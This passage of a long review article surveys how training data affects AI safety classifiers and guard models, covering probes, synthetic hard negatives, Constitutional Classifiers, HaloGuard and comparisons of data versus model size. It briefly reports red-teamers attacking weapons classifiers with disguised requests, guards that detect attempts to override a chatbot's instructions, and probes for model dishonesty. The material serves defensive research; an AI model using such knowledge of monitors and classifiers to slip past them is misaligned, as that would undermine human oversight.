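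Half of the possible improvement took about 22 examples for high stakes and for harmful replies, but 164 for instruction-following. Checkervarty then trained probes on one kind of conversation at a time and found that the three concepts were almost equally easy. Within a single kind, half the improvement took 7 to 11 examples. The difference was in how well one kind prepared a probe for the others:

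| Concept | AUC on kinds absent from training | Examples needed for half the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| High stakes | 0.98 | 22 |
| Harmful reply | 0.86 | 22 |
| Following the instruction | 0.80 | 164 |

Training a probe to detect unjustified refusals does little to help it detect embellished summaries, though both are failures to follow instructions, so the training data for this concept needs examples of every kind of failure. For detecting high-stakes conversations, medical examples can largely replace the other kinds. The concepts ranked in the same order on real examples, and the order did not depend on which language model wrote the training data.

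This gives developers a cheap check before they order more labels. They can list the kinds of content a category covers, collect a few dozen examples of each, train a classifier on one kind and test it on the others. The check can't reveal kinds missing from the list. If the scores are high, more examples of any kind will help about equally, and the developer will soon have enough. If they are low, the budget should go to the kinds with the fewest examples.

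### When unsafe examples can be counted on one hand

For some dangers, a developer may have only a few real cases and no good way to find more. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested whether many negative examples can make up for this. They trained probes to detect spam, using 1 to 10 spam emails. AUC was on average 0.045 higher with 1,750 ordinary emails than with equal numbers of spam and ordinary emails. In a test of detecting dishonesty in a language model, 340 honest answers improved AUC by 0.055.

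Large numbers of ordinary texts are useful when unsafe examples are extremely scarce, although they add little to most training sets. The probe learns from them how much normal texts vary, and the training procedure can give each unsafe example more weight so that the ordinary ones do not dominate. With 50 to 150 unsafe examples, the additional ordinary texts barely improved AUC.

Tyagi and Heimersheim acknowledge that spam is an easy concept for a modern language model, so a probe might learn much less from a handful of examples of a subtle danger. On text messages instead of emails, the probes trained with many negatives had slightly lower recall at a 1% false-positive rate.

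### When a small set is enough

The best-supported reason to use a small training set is that the base model is already strong. The same labels improved Google's larger model but not its smaller one, and Wu and Wei found the same pattern across five model families. A quick way to judge a base model is to test it with the written policy before any training. If it already gets most cases right, a few hundred labels may be enough to correct its recurring errors.

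The policy should also be narrow, or at least consist of categories whose examples resemble one another. Clickbait meets this condition better than the 14 harm categories in PL-Guard. After 6,487 examples, HerBERT already separated safe from unsafe texts well, but its F1 for naming the right category was only 0.534, rising to 0.663 with the full training set.

Expert labels matter more as the training set gets smaller. Random mistakes largely cancel out in a set of 100,000, but in a set of 250, a few wrong labels may be the model's only examples of one kind of ad. This is a good reason to pay for experts, even though Google's experiment did not measure the effect of expert labels separately.

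The case for boundary examples is weaker than Google's results suggest. To find difficult examples, Sreedhar and colleagues had a trained guard judge each training example four times. It was right all four times on 85% of them. The team added extra copies of the examples it got right two or three times and trained again, which improved F1 by only about 0.5%. The guard had already seen these examples, and nobody had rechecked their labels. Boundary examples probably help most when they are new to the model and an expert has labelled them. A weak base model also needs easy examples.

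A classifier trained on few examples still needs a large test set. To measure a false-positive rate of 1% to within 0.2 percentage points, a developer needs about 9,500 safe texts. When nearly all traffic is safe, these take little labelling, because people only have to read the hundred or so that the classifier flags. Finding enough unsafe texts to measure recall takes much more work, and using active learning to find them would bias the measurement, because it chooses texts according to the scores of the classifier being tested.

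Developers can also plot their own learning curve by training on a quarter, a half and all of their examples. Checkervarty treats a curve as flat once doubling the data raises AUC by no more than 0.01. If the curve is flat on the existing test but the classifier still fails on new traffic, the next examples to label should come from that traffic.

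## Can generated examples replace collected ones?

Synthetic data, meaning training examples written by a language model, can replace many collected examples, especially for rare harms and hard negatives. It is a poor substitute for ordinary user messages and for test data. Most developers who have had good results with it still mix in some text written by people.

### Writing a training set from rules

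Anthropic's weapons classifiers are the best-known example. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the first version, published in January 2025. They started from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language that says which content to block and which to allow. For chemical weapons, they built the training data as follows:

1. They wrote harmful rules, covering for example the purchase of restricted chemicals, and harmless rules, such as explaining school chemistry or listing common medicines. Some "harmless" rules cover other crimes, such as counterfeiting money, because this classifier is only meant to detect chemical weapons.
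2. A "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic had trained to help but not to refuse, wrote queries for the categories in the rules.
3. The same model wrote harmful and harmless answers to each query, to train the output classifier.
4. Another model removed refusals. Even a helpful-only model sometimes refuses, and a refusal with the label "harmful" would teach the classifier to block refusals.
5. Language models multiplied the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, changing the instructions around them and imitating known ways of disguising a request.
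6. The team added a pool of ordinary harmless queries and answers. It collected these from contractors and did not use its customers' conversations.

When the team found a weakness, it could change the rules and generate new data without a new round of collection.

Examples made this way can teach a classifier to stop human attackers. About 183 active red-teamers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking the first system, which covered several kinds of weapon. None got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gave. But the system refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it too strict for normal use. An improved version covering the same kinds of weapon had a false-positive rate of about 1.7%. By then, the team had expanded the harmless rules, added data and chosen new thresholds, so the drop doesn't show how much the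 harmless rules contributed.

### How harmless rules help to catch harmful requests

In a separate experiment, Sharma and colleagues trained the chemical-weapons classifiers with and without the examples generated from the harmless rules, and kept the pool of ordinary harmless text in both versions. Adding the examples improved robustness by "over 40%".

Robustness here appears to mean recall on attacks at a threshold that keeps false alarms below fixed limits, since Sharma and colleagues measure it that way in their other comparisons. They don't say whether recall rose by 40 percentage points or by 40% of its earlier value. If recall had started at 50%, a rise of 40 percentage points would bring it to 90%, while a 40% relative rise would bring it to 70%. Either would be a large effect for examples that contain nothing the classifier should block.

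Training on safe examples can raise recall because it allows a lower threshold. Suppose a classifier gives chemistry homework a score of 0.8 and some disguised harmful requests a score of 0.6. To avoid blocking homework, the developer must set the threshold above 0.8, so the classifier misses the harmful requests. If training on harmless chemistry lowers the homework's score to 0.3, the developer can set the threshold at 0.4 and catch those requests.

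The team also removed the harmless data one type at a time: harmless chemistry, crimes unrelated to chemistry, and everyday subjects such as gardening. Each removal made the classifiers worse, especially the output classifier. The generated examples were therefore still needed alongside the pool of ordinary text.

Hard negatives can also be too close to the harmful examples. For the chemical-weapons classifiers, the team left out data from automated red teaming, even though it had helped an earlier version. The supposedly benign examples in that data were so similar to the prohibited content that they made the labels noisy.

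The finished classifiers still did worse on chemistry than on other subjects. They raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a random sample of Claude.ai conversations, but by 3.4 points on public chat logs about chemistry. They also wrongly flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a graduate-level test, compared with 1.5% in an easier test. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the classifiers' limited understanding of science, and larger classifiers did make fewer of these errors. The rules for harmless content may also contribute, since they mostly list household, school and industrial chemistry.

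### One pair, worked through

A generated hard negative can be matched to a particular harmful example, so that the two share a topic and most of their words. Here is such a pair for fraud:

- **Harmful:** "Write a text message that looks like it's from a bank, so that people send me their passcodes."
- **Harmless:** "How do I recognise a text message that looks like it's from my bank but is after my passcode?"

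The effect on training follows from the update rule for a single classification head, where each example changes the weights by $\eta\,(y-p)\,h$. Let $t$ be the average of the two prompts' embeddings, which represents what they have in common, and let $d$ be half the difference between them, so the harmful prompt's embedding is $t + d$ and the harmless one's is $t - d$. Suppose the classifier gives both the same probability $p$ of being unsafe.

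If the developer trains only on the harmful prompt, the weights change by $\eta\,(1-p)(t+d)$. The classifier learns to treat the shared part as a sign of danger, so it will also give higher scores to honest questions about bank messages. Training on both prompts gives:

$$\eta\,\bigl[(1-p)(t+d) - p\,(t-d)\bigr] = \eta\,\bigl[(1-2p)\,t + d\bigr]$$

At $p = 0.5$, the shared part cancels out and the classifier learns only from the difference. At $p = 0.2$, the shared part still has a weight of 0.6, which shrinks as the two scores rise towards 0.5.

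The harmful prompt is a command and the harmless one is a question, so they differ in form as well as intent. If every pair followed that pattern, the classifier could learn to flag commands and allow questions. It would then block "Write a leaflet that warns pensioners about fake bank messages". A developer therefore has to vary the form, length and tone of both the harmful and harmless prompts.

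Some requests are neither clearly harmful nor clearly harmless. A company might ask for a realistic fake bank message to use in staff training, and a criminal could send the same request. Somebody has to decide whether the policy allows it before any pair of examples can teach a classifier the right answer.

### HaloGuard's 1.26 million records

Astroware applied this idea when it built the training data for its guard. According to *HaloGuard 1.0*, the company wrote 46 sets of rules, 29 for harmful subjects and 17 for harmless ones, and divided them into 2,940 subcategories. For each harmful subcategory, it listed words that harmful and innocent requests share, and the innocent uses that a classifier would most easily confuse with harmful ones. For arson, the shared words include "accelerant" and "ignition point", and the innocent uses include analysing a fire-investigation report.

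A language model then wrote a harmful prompt and its harmless twin together, so that they had a similar style. The twin approached the subject from one of nine legitimate angles, such as law, history, journalism or crime detection. Astroware based the twins on real statutes, court cases and agencies. Astroware checked these references and corrected the errors it found in about 3% of them.

The finished corpus has three parts:

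| Type of record | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 440,545 | 35.0% |
| Harmless but close to a harmful subject | 602,769 | 47.9% |
| Ordinary harmless | 216,137 | 17.2% |

Hard negatives and everyday harmless examples address different false alarms. Hard negatives help when a guard model blocks a question about recognising fraud because it resembles a request to commit it. A guard model may also block an ordinary request because of an odd format or an aggressive tone, and preventing this requires a wide range of everyday examples.

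The total overstates the amount of independent material because nearly 780,000 records are translations. Astroware matched every harmful subcategory with a harmless one, but most individual records have no counterpart. Only 231,231 records in the larger pool the corpus came from were linked to one.

Pairs can also distort test results. If a harmful prompt is in the training set and its twin is in the test set, a classifier may do well or badly on the twin because it learned the topic in training. Astroware therefore kept each prompt and all its variants, including its twin and translations, in the same portion of the data.

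The smaller HaloGuard model, with 0.8 billion parameters, averaged an F1 of 0.909 on seven public tests. The best guard it was compared with, a much larger model, averaged 0.870. That is a strong result for a corpus built mostly from generated text, but it is weak evidence that the pairs helped, because *HaloGuard 1.0* reports no comparison with a model trained without them.

Not all of the data was generated, because Astroware also used prompts from the training portions of existing datasets as examples of style and as extra hard negatives. The guard's largest leads over the best competing score were on ToxicChat (7.9 points) and WildGuard's test (7.0 points), both from datasets that had supplied such prompts. On the three tests from datasets that had not, it led by 2.7 points on one, tied on another and trailed by 1.3 points on the third. Some competitors had also trained on WildGuard's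 data, so this overlap may explain only part of the lead.

### Using a stereotype and mentioning it

IBM researchers arrived at a similar kind of pair after one of their classifiers failed. In *When in Doubt, Cascade*, Nagireddy, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) describe training a small text encoder on four human-curated datasets to detect social bias in language models' answers. It flagged far too many harmless answers, many of which began with words like "It is not accurate to say that" and then repeated a stereotype to reject it.

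Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them. "Old people can't learn anything new" uses a stereotype, while "It's wrong to say that old people can't learn anything new" only mentions it. Similarly, a user may insult somebody with a slur or ask why it is offensive. A classifier that relies on particular words will flag both use and mention.

The team had the language model Mixtral list about 50 kinds of social bias and then write pairs of biased and unbiased statements about each. It generated almost a million pairs, or nearly two million statements, in about a day. Only about 300,000 statements remained after the team removed duplicates, so roughly 85% of the output was repetition.

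The team tested its classifiers on 10,396 texts, half of them hate speech and half of them replies that argue against it:

| Training data | Harmless replies flagged | Hate speech missed |
|---|---|---|
| Four human-curated datasets | 82.4% | 5.0% |
| The four datasets and about 1,000 generated examples | 70.6% | 4.0% |
| About 1,000 generated examples | 43.3% | 9.4% |
| All the generated examples | 36.6% | 4.1% |
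| Two classifiers in sequence | 32.7% | 8.3% |

In the last row, a classifier trained on the human-curated data screens each text first. If it flags the text, a classifier trained on the generated data labels the text as either using the stereotype or only mentioning it.

The generated examples did much better than the collected ones, and about a thousand were enough to achieve most of the reduction in false alarms. Mixing that thousand into the collected data helped much less, probably because there were so few of them. The order in which a developer combines the two kinds of data can therefore matter.

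Nagireddy and colleagues designed their examples to fix one weakness and tested the classifiers only on cases that exposed it, so the comparison doesn't show that generated text is better in general. Even the best of these small classifiers flagged about a third of the harmless replies, compared with 9.3% for the original Llama Guard, which has over 60 times as many parameters.

One reason may be that many of the generated "mentions" don't quote a stereotype and reject it. For example, a statement that pagans are superficial is paired with a harmless one that pagans have different values and priorities, which is fair and on the same topic but doesn't refer to the stereotype. A classifier could learn from such pairs to look for balanced wording and still have trouble with a blunt reply that repeats an insult in order to reject it.

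### When generated data makes a classifier worse

Generated examples can harm a classifier if their labels are not checked. In 2022, Markov and colleagues at OpenAI generated twice as many examples as they had in their labelled training set. They did not check each label, but marked an example "undesired" if its prompt had asked for undesired text or had contained only undesired examples. Adding this data made the classifier worse.

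Wrong labels in generated examples can quickly raise the error rate of the whole training set. Suppose a developer has 10,000 labelled examples, 2% of them wrong, and adds 20,000 generated ones, 15% of them wrong. The combined set has 3,200 wrong labels, an error rate of almost 11%. The generated examples would have to teach the classifier a great deal to make up for the added errors.

Other generated examples did help OpenAI. To get started on self-harm and graphic violence, where public data was scarce, the team gave GPT-3 a template with randomly chosen details, such as the narrator's age, the type of text, the spelling quality and a required word. The random details made the results more varied, and the team labelled them afterwards. For rare categories, the team showed the model a few real examples, asked for more, and sent the results to labellers.

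The team also built 69,000 curated examples to correct particular errors. An early model had rated the phrase "black women" as hateful, so the team wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish". The sentence was hateful if the subject was a group of people and safe if it was an object such as a black blanket. The label followed from the template, and neither the insult nor the group's name was enough on its own to make a sentence hateful. These examples are also hard negatives, though cruder than HaloGuard's.

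The table shows the average precision (precision averaged over all levels of recall) of classifiers tested on OpenAI's traffic. Each column adds to the training data in the column before it.

| Category | 90,000 public examples | Plus 69,000 curated synthetic examples | Plus 60,000 labelled examples from traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful content | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Hateful threats | 0.393 | 0.570 | 0.851 |
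| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.326 | 0.453 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

Among these four categories, the curated synthetic examples helped most with the two kinds of hate, which they were largely written to address, but the score for graphic violence fell. Adding slightly fewer real examples then produced a larger gain in all four categories. The team did not test the real examples without the synthetic ones, so the synthetic ones may have contributed little to the final scores.

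Curated synthetic data probably works and noisy synthetic data probably doesn't, but the two experiments had different baselines. The gain from 0.417 to 0.551 was over a classifier trained only on public data, while the noisy examples were added to a large set of well-labelled data. Markov and colleagues point out that earlier studies which found noisy synthetic data useful had only a handful of labels. A developer with almost no data may therefore gain from examples that would harm a well-trained classifier. GPT-3 was also much weaker at writing than current models, which follow instructions better and should produce fewer wrong labels.

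### The style of real users

According to *HaloGuard 1.0*, generated prompts tend to be grammatically uniform and unusually explicit, and a classifier may learn these patterns instead of the policy. Real users make typing errors, leave out context and send fragments. Astroware therefore gave its prompt-generating model real prompts to imitate. The generated prompts still tended to be longer than requested, so Astroware asked for more short prompts than it needed.

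Style becomes a serious problem when only one class of examples is generated. *Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) describes two small guards built at the bank JPMorgan Chase for financial chatbots, one to detect off-topic questions and one to detect attempts to override the chatbot's instructions. The safe training examples were real user questions, while all the unsafe ones were generated. A guard could separate the two just by learning to recognise generated text. It would then do well in training but miss unsafe messages written by real users.

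The team tried to make the generated examples hard to recognise:

1. A generator, which is a language model, reads a description of the forbidden behaviour and some real questions, and writes unsafe ones.
2. A second language model, the discriminator, sees a real question and a generated one. It guesses which is which and explains its guess.
3. An optimiser uses the explanations to rewrite the generator's instructions, keeping what fooled the discriminator and removing what gave the text away.
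4. The cycle repeats until further changes bring little improvement or it reaches a fixed limit.

At first, the team also tried to improve the discriminator's instructions. But every generated example it received was harmful, so the revised instructions soon had it look for harmful content instead of signs of generated text. The team therefore kept the instructions fixed.

For comparison, the team trained the same one-billion-parameter model on examples that the generator wrote in a single pass. The tests contained only real questions labelled by people. Each score is the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe questions, and the last column is calculated from the make-up of each test.

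| Guard | Single pass | Full process | A guard that never flags anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-topic questions | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| Attempts to override instructions | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.45 |

For off-topic questions, the guard trained on single-pass data scored barely better than one that lets everything through. The improvement was much smaller for attempts to override instructions, perhaps because those attempts have distinctive wording that a generator can easily produce.

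The off-topic test had only 46 unsafe questions, so the exact scores are uncertain. Lakara and colleagues also had no guard trained on real unsafe questions for comparison, so they can't tell how much better collected examples would have been. The discriminator never checks whether a generated question breaks the rules, and a process that rewards only realism could produce ordinary questions labelled "unsafe".

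### Harms that nobody listed

A model that writes examples from rules covers what the rules include. If a company forgets to list fake charity appeals under fraud, the model may never write one, and generating more examples will not fill the gap. Very fine categories, like HaloGuard's 2,940, reduce the problem because they make the model write about unusual cases. They can't remove it, because people still have to think of the categories or accept a model's list, as IBM did.

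Collected data can reveal what a policy has missed, as the annotators' "Other" labels did for Nvidia's Aegis 2.0. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic used false alarms in a similar way. In preliminary tests, they identified harmless subjects that a classifier wrongly blocked, added them to the rules defining harmless content and retrained the classifier, which reduced the errors. The rules improved because the researchers tested the classifier on text that had not been generated from those rules.

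### When one model writes, labels and tests

A language model that writes examples also makes many small decisions about what counts as harmful. If it treats any discussion of lock-picking as criminal, it will write harmful examples about locksmiths and leave locksmiths out of the harmless ones. If the same model then checks the labels, it will probably approve them. A test set from the same model would contain the same mistake, so the classifier would get a high score for repeating it.

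Using several models helps only if they don't share biases. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) describes how Ant Group used 74 open models to generate training data for a guard that protects AI agents. All four sizes of the guard had an F1 of at least 94% on tests that Ant Group made with a similar process. The largest scored 91.3% on prompts adapted from five public datasets.

The drop is modest, which suggests that the guard learned much more than patterns specific to its generators. But the two figures are not directly comparable. About two-thirds of the prompts from public datasets were unsafe, compared with just under half in the company's own tests, and a higher share of unsafe prompts tends to raise F1. The labels on the public prompts were also not fully independent of the training data, because seven language models voted on them and two of those models had also checked the training data.

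Testing a classifier only on synthetic data can hide poor performance on real data. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a classifier on synthetic images with correct labels and real images with deliberately wrong ones. The classifier did poorly on real images, but a test on synthetic images alone would not have revealed this. It could treat the two kinds of image differently because they were easy to tell apart, even though the researchers had generated the synthetic images from descriptions of the real ones. Nobody would mislabel real data on purpose, but a safety classifier that handles generated prompts well and real ones badly would also do well on a generated test. Even a developer who generates all the training data therefore needs real messages, labelled by people, to choose between classifiers and set their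 thresholds.

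## Does the data matter more than the model?

Changing either the training data or the model can move a safety classifier's score by more than 30 points, and which matters more depends on the project. In one Singaporean experiment, a strong model did badly when trained on data from elsewhere, and weaker models did badly even with the right data.

Most published comparisons can't separate the effect of the training data from the effect of the model. For example, LionGuard 2 had an F1 of 0.881 and Llama Guard 4 had 0.606 on the public test RabakBench in Singlish, Singapore's mixture of English with Chinese, Malay and Tamil. But the two classifiers have different base models, training data and policies, so the scores don't show which difference caused the gap. Alderete and colleagues found the same problem in much of the research they reviewed, where teams often compared a new classifier with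 others that used a different model and different data.

### Experiments that change one thing

A few teams have kept most of a classifier fixed and changed one part. Tan and colleagues did this while designing LionGuard 2. Alderete and colleagues compared an encoder, which reads the whole prompt at once, with a matching decoder, which reads from left to right as chatbots do. Yu, Wang and colleagues (*CHILLGuard*, 2026) trained guards of three sizes on Chinese prompts, using 31 categories based on Chinese regulations. Liao, Li and colleagues (*CompanionSafe*, 2026) built CompanionGuard to detect harmful replies from AI companions, such as attempts to manipulate the user. Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues at Apple (*Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, 2025) compared a large and a small model and tested a way to clean the data.

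The last two rows of the table show balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsafe prompts and the share of safe prompts that a classifier gets right.

| Team | What changed | What stayed the same | Scores | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Data: public English texts, local comments, or both | Embedding and small network | F1 0.453, 0.803, 0.815 | 36 |
| Yu and colleagues | Data: original set, or the same set plus generated rewrites | Model with 1.7 billion parameters | F1 0.638, 0.827 | 19 |
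| Yu and colleagues | Data: as above | Model with 8 billion parameters | F1 0.789, 0.898 | 11 |
| Ilin and colleagues | Data: original or cleaned | Model with 300 million parameters | F1 0.492, 0.589 (ToxicChat) | 10 |
| Liao and colleagues | Data: whole conversations, or conversations cut at the first harmful reply | Llama Guard 3 | Accuracy 70.3%, 73.5% | 3 |
| Tan and colleagues | Model: six embeddings | Training data and small network | F1 0.446 to 0.881 (Singlish) | 44 |
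| Yu and colleagues | Model: 1.7, 4 or 8 billion parameters | Original training set | F1 0.638, 0.799, 0.789 | 16 |
| Liao and colleagues | Model: Qwen3Guard, Qwen3-8B or Llama Guard 3 | Training data | Accuracy 67.0%, 68.3%, 73.5% | 7 |
| Ilin and colleagues | Model: 7 billion or 300 million parameters | Training data | F1 0.735, 0.793 (WildGuard) | 6 |
| Alderete and colleagues | Model: decoder or encoder | Training data and method | Balanced accuracy 80.8%, 84.6% | 4 |
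| Alderete and colleagues | Method: LoRA (a cheap form of fine-tuning) or full fine-tuning | Training data and encoder | Balanced accuracy 82.6%, 84.6% | 2 |

The teams used different tests, so a 10-point gap in one row may matter more than a 15-point gap in another. Comparing rows from the same team is safer.

### LionGuard 2: local comments and strong embeddings

In LionGuard 2, OpenAI's embedding model turns each text into 3,072 numbers, which pass through two small layers to seven heads. Six cover hate, insults, sexual content, violence, self-harm and other misconduct. For categories with two levels of severity, the head gives two probabilities: $p_1$, that the text reaches at least the lower level, and $p_2$, that it reaches the higher one. The network keeps $p_2$ no larger than $p_1$, because any text that reaches the higher level also reaches the lower one. For example, hate speech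 that calls for violence is also discriminatory.

The seventh head only classifies text as safe or unsafe. Adding it raised the overall F1, although its output was inconsistent with that of the category heads on about 5% of texts across five test sets.

The final training set had 20,333 comments from Singaporean forums, 2,098 comments that GPT-4o mini had rewritten as questions to a chatbot, and 3,776 public English texts. With the same architecture, training on local comments alone gave an average F1 of 0.803, compared with 0.453 for public English texts alone. Adding the public texts to the local comments raised it to 0.815. Tan and colleagues also tried Aegis 2.0 and two other public datasets but dropped them because they made the classifier worse.

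A difference in policy probably explains little of the 35-point gap, because the team had a language model relabel the public texts. The texts' language and subjects are a better explanation. The public texts the team kept were requests to chatbots, Reddit posts about suicide and titles of pornographic videos, from which a classifier can learn little about how Singaporeans insult one another. The amount of data may also matter. If the experiment used the same texts as the final training set, it had more than five local comments for every public text. Most of the team's tests were in Singlish or another of Singapore's languages, which also favours local training data.

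The choice of embedding mattered about as much. When the team trained the same small network on six embeddings, F1 on Singlish ranged from 0.446 to 0.881.

One row of this comparison is unreliable, even in the published version. Tan and colleagues give Alibaba's Qwen3 embedding the same scores as one of Cohere's on Chinese, Malay and Tamil. They also give it an F1 of 0.872 on their own test set, which would be the highest there, although they describe OpenAI's embedding as the best. Without that row, F1 on that set ranged from 0.632 to 0.770, a gap of 14 points. Removing the row doesn't change the Singlish range.

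An earlier pilot on about 31,000 Singlish sentences compared this design with fine-tuned models:

| Classifier | F1, own test set | F1, RabakBench Singlish | Training time and hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI embedding with a small network | 0.829 | 0.858 | 1 minute, ordinary processor |
| Llama Guard 3, fine-tuned | 0.821 | 0.898 | 16 hours, A100 GPU |
| Arctic Embed 2.0, fine-tuned | 0.741 | 0.673 | 3 hours, T4 GPU |

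The small network matched Llama Guard 3 on the team's own test but scored four points lower on RabakBench. RabakBench contains 1,341 Singlish texts, so the difference is probably not due to chance. Whether four points are worth 16 hours of GPU time depends on how often the developer has to retrain.

Local data also improved Llama Guard 3, which was already a guard model. Its F1 on the same Singlish texts was 0.552 before the fine-tuning and almost 35 points higher afterwards. Some of that gain came from learning the Singapore government's policy, which differs from Meta's.

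### Better data and bigger models overlap

Yu and colleagues varied both the data and the size of the model, which makes it possible to see how the two interact. All their guards started from Alibaba's Qwen3 models. They built the data in stages:

1. They trained a first classifier on 405,007 labelled prompts.
2. A language model with few safety restrictions rewrote each prompt four times to make it harder to classify. The team trained a new classifier on the original prompts and the rewrites.
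3. They used this classifier's mistakes to train the rewriting model to produce harder examples.
4. They trained the final classifier from scratch on the original prompts and the harder rewrites.

The table shows F1 on the team's own test of 51,745 prompts.

| Model size | Original prompts | With the first rewrites | With the harder rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 0.638 | 0.774 | 0.827 |
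| 4 billion | 0.799 | 0.855 | 0.894 |
| 8 billion | 0.789 | 0.844 | 0.898 |

The smallest model with the best data beat the largest model with the original data, but this doesn't settle which matters more. Going from the smallest model with the original data to the largest model with the best data raises F1 by 26 points. If a developer improves the data first, the data adds 19 points and the larger model adds seven. If the developer switches to the larger model first, the model adds 15 points and the data adds 11. Data therefore accounts for either 73% or 42% of the same improvement. The share depends on the order because better data and a larger model fix many of the same errors, and those errors are counted towards whichever change is made first.

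The effect of training data may be smaller on real traffic. Yu and colleagues made much of their test set by the same process as the original training data, including prompts rewritten to hide harmful intent. A classifier trained on more disguised prompts should do well on such a test. The scores may also depend on chance. When the team used a standard method to train the rewriting model, the final F1 was 10 points lower for the smallest guard but only about one point lower for the other two. One poor training run could explain such an uneven difference.

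The Polish experiment by Krasnodębska and colleagues showed a similar pattern. As the training set grew, the gap between their three base models shrank from 11 points to 1 on the team's own test, and from 40 points to 14 on the translated WildGuard test. The choice of base model therefore matters most when labels are scarce, though it can still matter when they are plentiful.

A larger model can still help after extra labels have stopped helping, according to Wu and Wei's formula for probes. For a model with seven billion parameters and 100,000 labels, more labels would add almost nothing to the AUC, but using a model about ten times as large would add 0.04.

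### Some gains from data may be threshold shifts

Two of the smaller data effects in the first table may be partly due to a change in how readily the classifier flags text. For CompanionGuard, Liao and colleagues located the first harmful reply in each unsafe conversation. They used the conversation up to and including that reply as an unsafe example, and the same text without the reply as a safe one. With the same number of examples, accuracy was 3.3 points higher than with training on whole conversations.

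The false-positive rate fell from 45.9% to 27.1%, or from about 151 to 89 of the 329 safe test examples. The published accuracy figures imply that recall also fell, from about 80% to 74%. With the new data, the classifier therefore raised about 62 fewer false alarms but missed about 34 more harmful examples. It may have learned to identify harmful replies more precisely, but raising the old classifier's threshold would also have reduced false alarms and increased misses. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a threshold-independent measure such as AUC.

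Apple's cleaning method raises the same doubt. Examples that a model still gets badly wrong after long training often have wrong labels, but it is hard to choose the loss above which to discard them. Ilin and colleagues added a term to the training objective that separates the examples' losses into groups, then discarded the group with the highest losses. F1 rose on all four of their tests. On ToxicChat it rose by 10 points, but average precision, which doesn't depend on a threshold, fell from 0.442 to 0.434. The cleaned data hardly changed how well the model ranked ToxicChat's prompts, so choosing a new threshold might have raised F1 as much. On WildGuard's test, both measures improved, which is better evidence that the cleaning helped.

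### How much does the base model add?

The most surprising evidence on size comes from Apple's comparison, in which a model with 300 million parameters beat Mistral-7B, which has over 20 times as many, on both measures and both tests. The result is encouraging for running a guard on a phone, but it is weak evidence that size doesn't matter. Mistral's F1 on ToxicChat was only 0.207, while a classifier that flagged everything would score about 0.14, since about 7% of the prompts are toxic. Mistral had learned very little about this kind of prompt, possibly because the training settings suited it badly.

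Other results on model size are mixed. On Yu and colleagues' Chinese test, versions of Qwen3Guard with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters scored 0.740, 0.763 and 0.774, a gain of 0.034 for 13 times as many parameters. Size mattered more in Google's experiment on advertisements, where the same few hundred expert labels greatly improved the larger model but not the smaller one.

Models of similar size can also differ. Liao and colleagues fine-tuned three models with about eight billion parameters on the same 16,846 examples:

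| Base model | Accuracy | F1, unsafe replies | Average F1 over all categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 73.5% | 0.775 | 0.683 |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.3% | 0.753 | 0.640 |
| Qwen3Guard | 67.0% | 0.699 | 0.595 |

Qwen3Guard's earlier safety training didn't help with companion conversations and may have hurt, perhaps because its labels followed another policy. Yet Llama Guard 3 also had earlier safety training, and it did best after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, its accuracy was 48.9%, lower than Qwen3Guard's 54.6%. Testing models before fine-tuning takes few resources and can rule out very weak ones, but it can also favour a model that won't be the best after fine-tuning.

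The team trained each base model once, with the same settings, and tested it on 857 examples. Each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about three points, so the two Qwen models are too close to rank. Llama Guard 3's lead is probably real for these settings, though another learning rate might have suited the Qwen models better.

Comparing guards that share a base model gives a rough test of how much other differences, such as training data, matter. In TRACE, Wu and colleagues found that YuFeng-XGuard did better than Qwen3Guard, although both started from Qwen3-8B. Yu and colleagues' largest guard also started from an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. It beat Qwen3Guard by 12 points on Yu and colleagues' own test, but the two were almost level on a Chinese translation of BeaverTails, at 0.797 and 0.791. Since the base models match, the 12-point gap must come from the training data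 or method, and much of it probably reflects a policy that only one of the guards had learned.

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic varied both the data and the model when they built their weapons classifiers. The classifiers improved with larger models, more training data and more kinds of augmentation, such as translations and disguised requests. They worked best when the team started from a model that had only been pretrained. One possible reason is that a model already trained as an assistant has learned what to refuse, and the classifier training has to undo some of that. This would fit Qwen3Guard's poor result, but not Llama Guard 3's good one.

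Developers can also use a very large model for classification without retraining most of it. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Anthropic researchers compared separate classifiers with ones that need less computation because they reuse the internal representations of the model they monitor. A linear probe did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the monitored model's size, and it added almost no computation. Retraining only the monitored model's final layer gave better results than a separate classifier a quarter of that model's size. The researchers had not yet tested these methods against attackers who adapt to them.

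### The training method

The most careful of these experiments tested the training method. Alderete and colleagues used an encoder and a decoder, each with 400 million parameters and pretrained on the same text. They fine-tuned both on the same 29,095 prompts from Aegis 2.0 and repeated most versions 15 times with different random seeds.

They compared full fine-tuning with LoRA, which is short for low-rank adaptation. LoRA leaves each weight matrix $W$ unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

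$$W' = W + s\,BA$$

Here $s$ is a fixed scale, and training changes only $B$ and $A$. A layer with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs has about 1.05 million weights, but in this experiment its $B$ and $A$ had a total of 32,768. Across the whole model, LoRA trained 8.1 million parameters, compared with 396 million for full fine-tuning.

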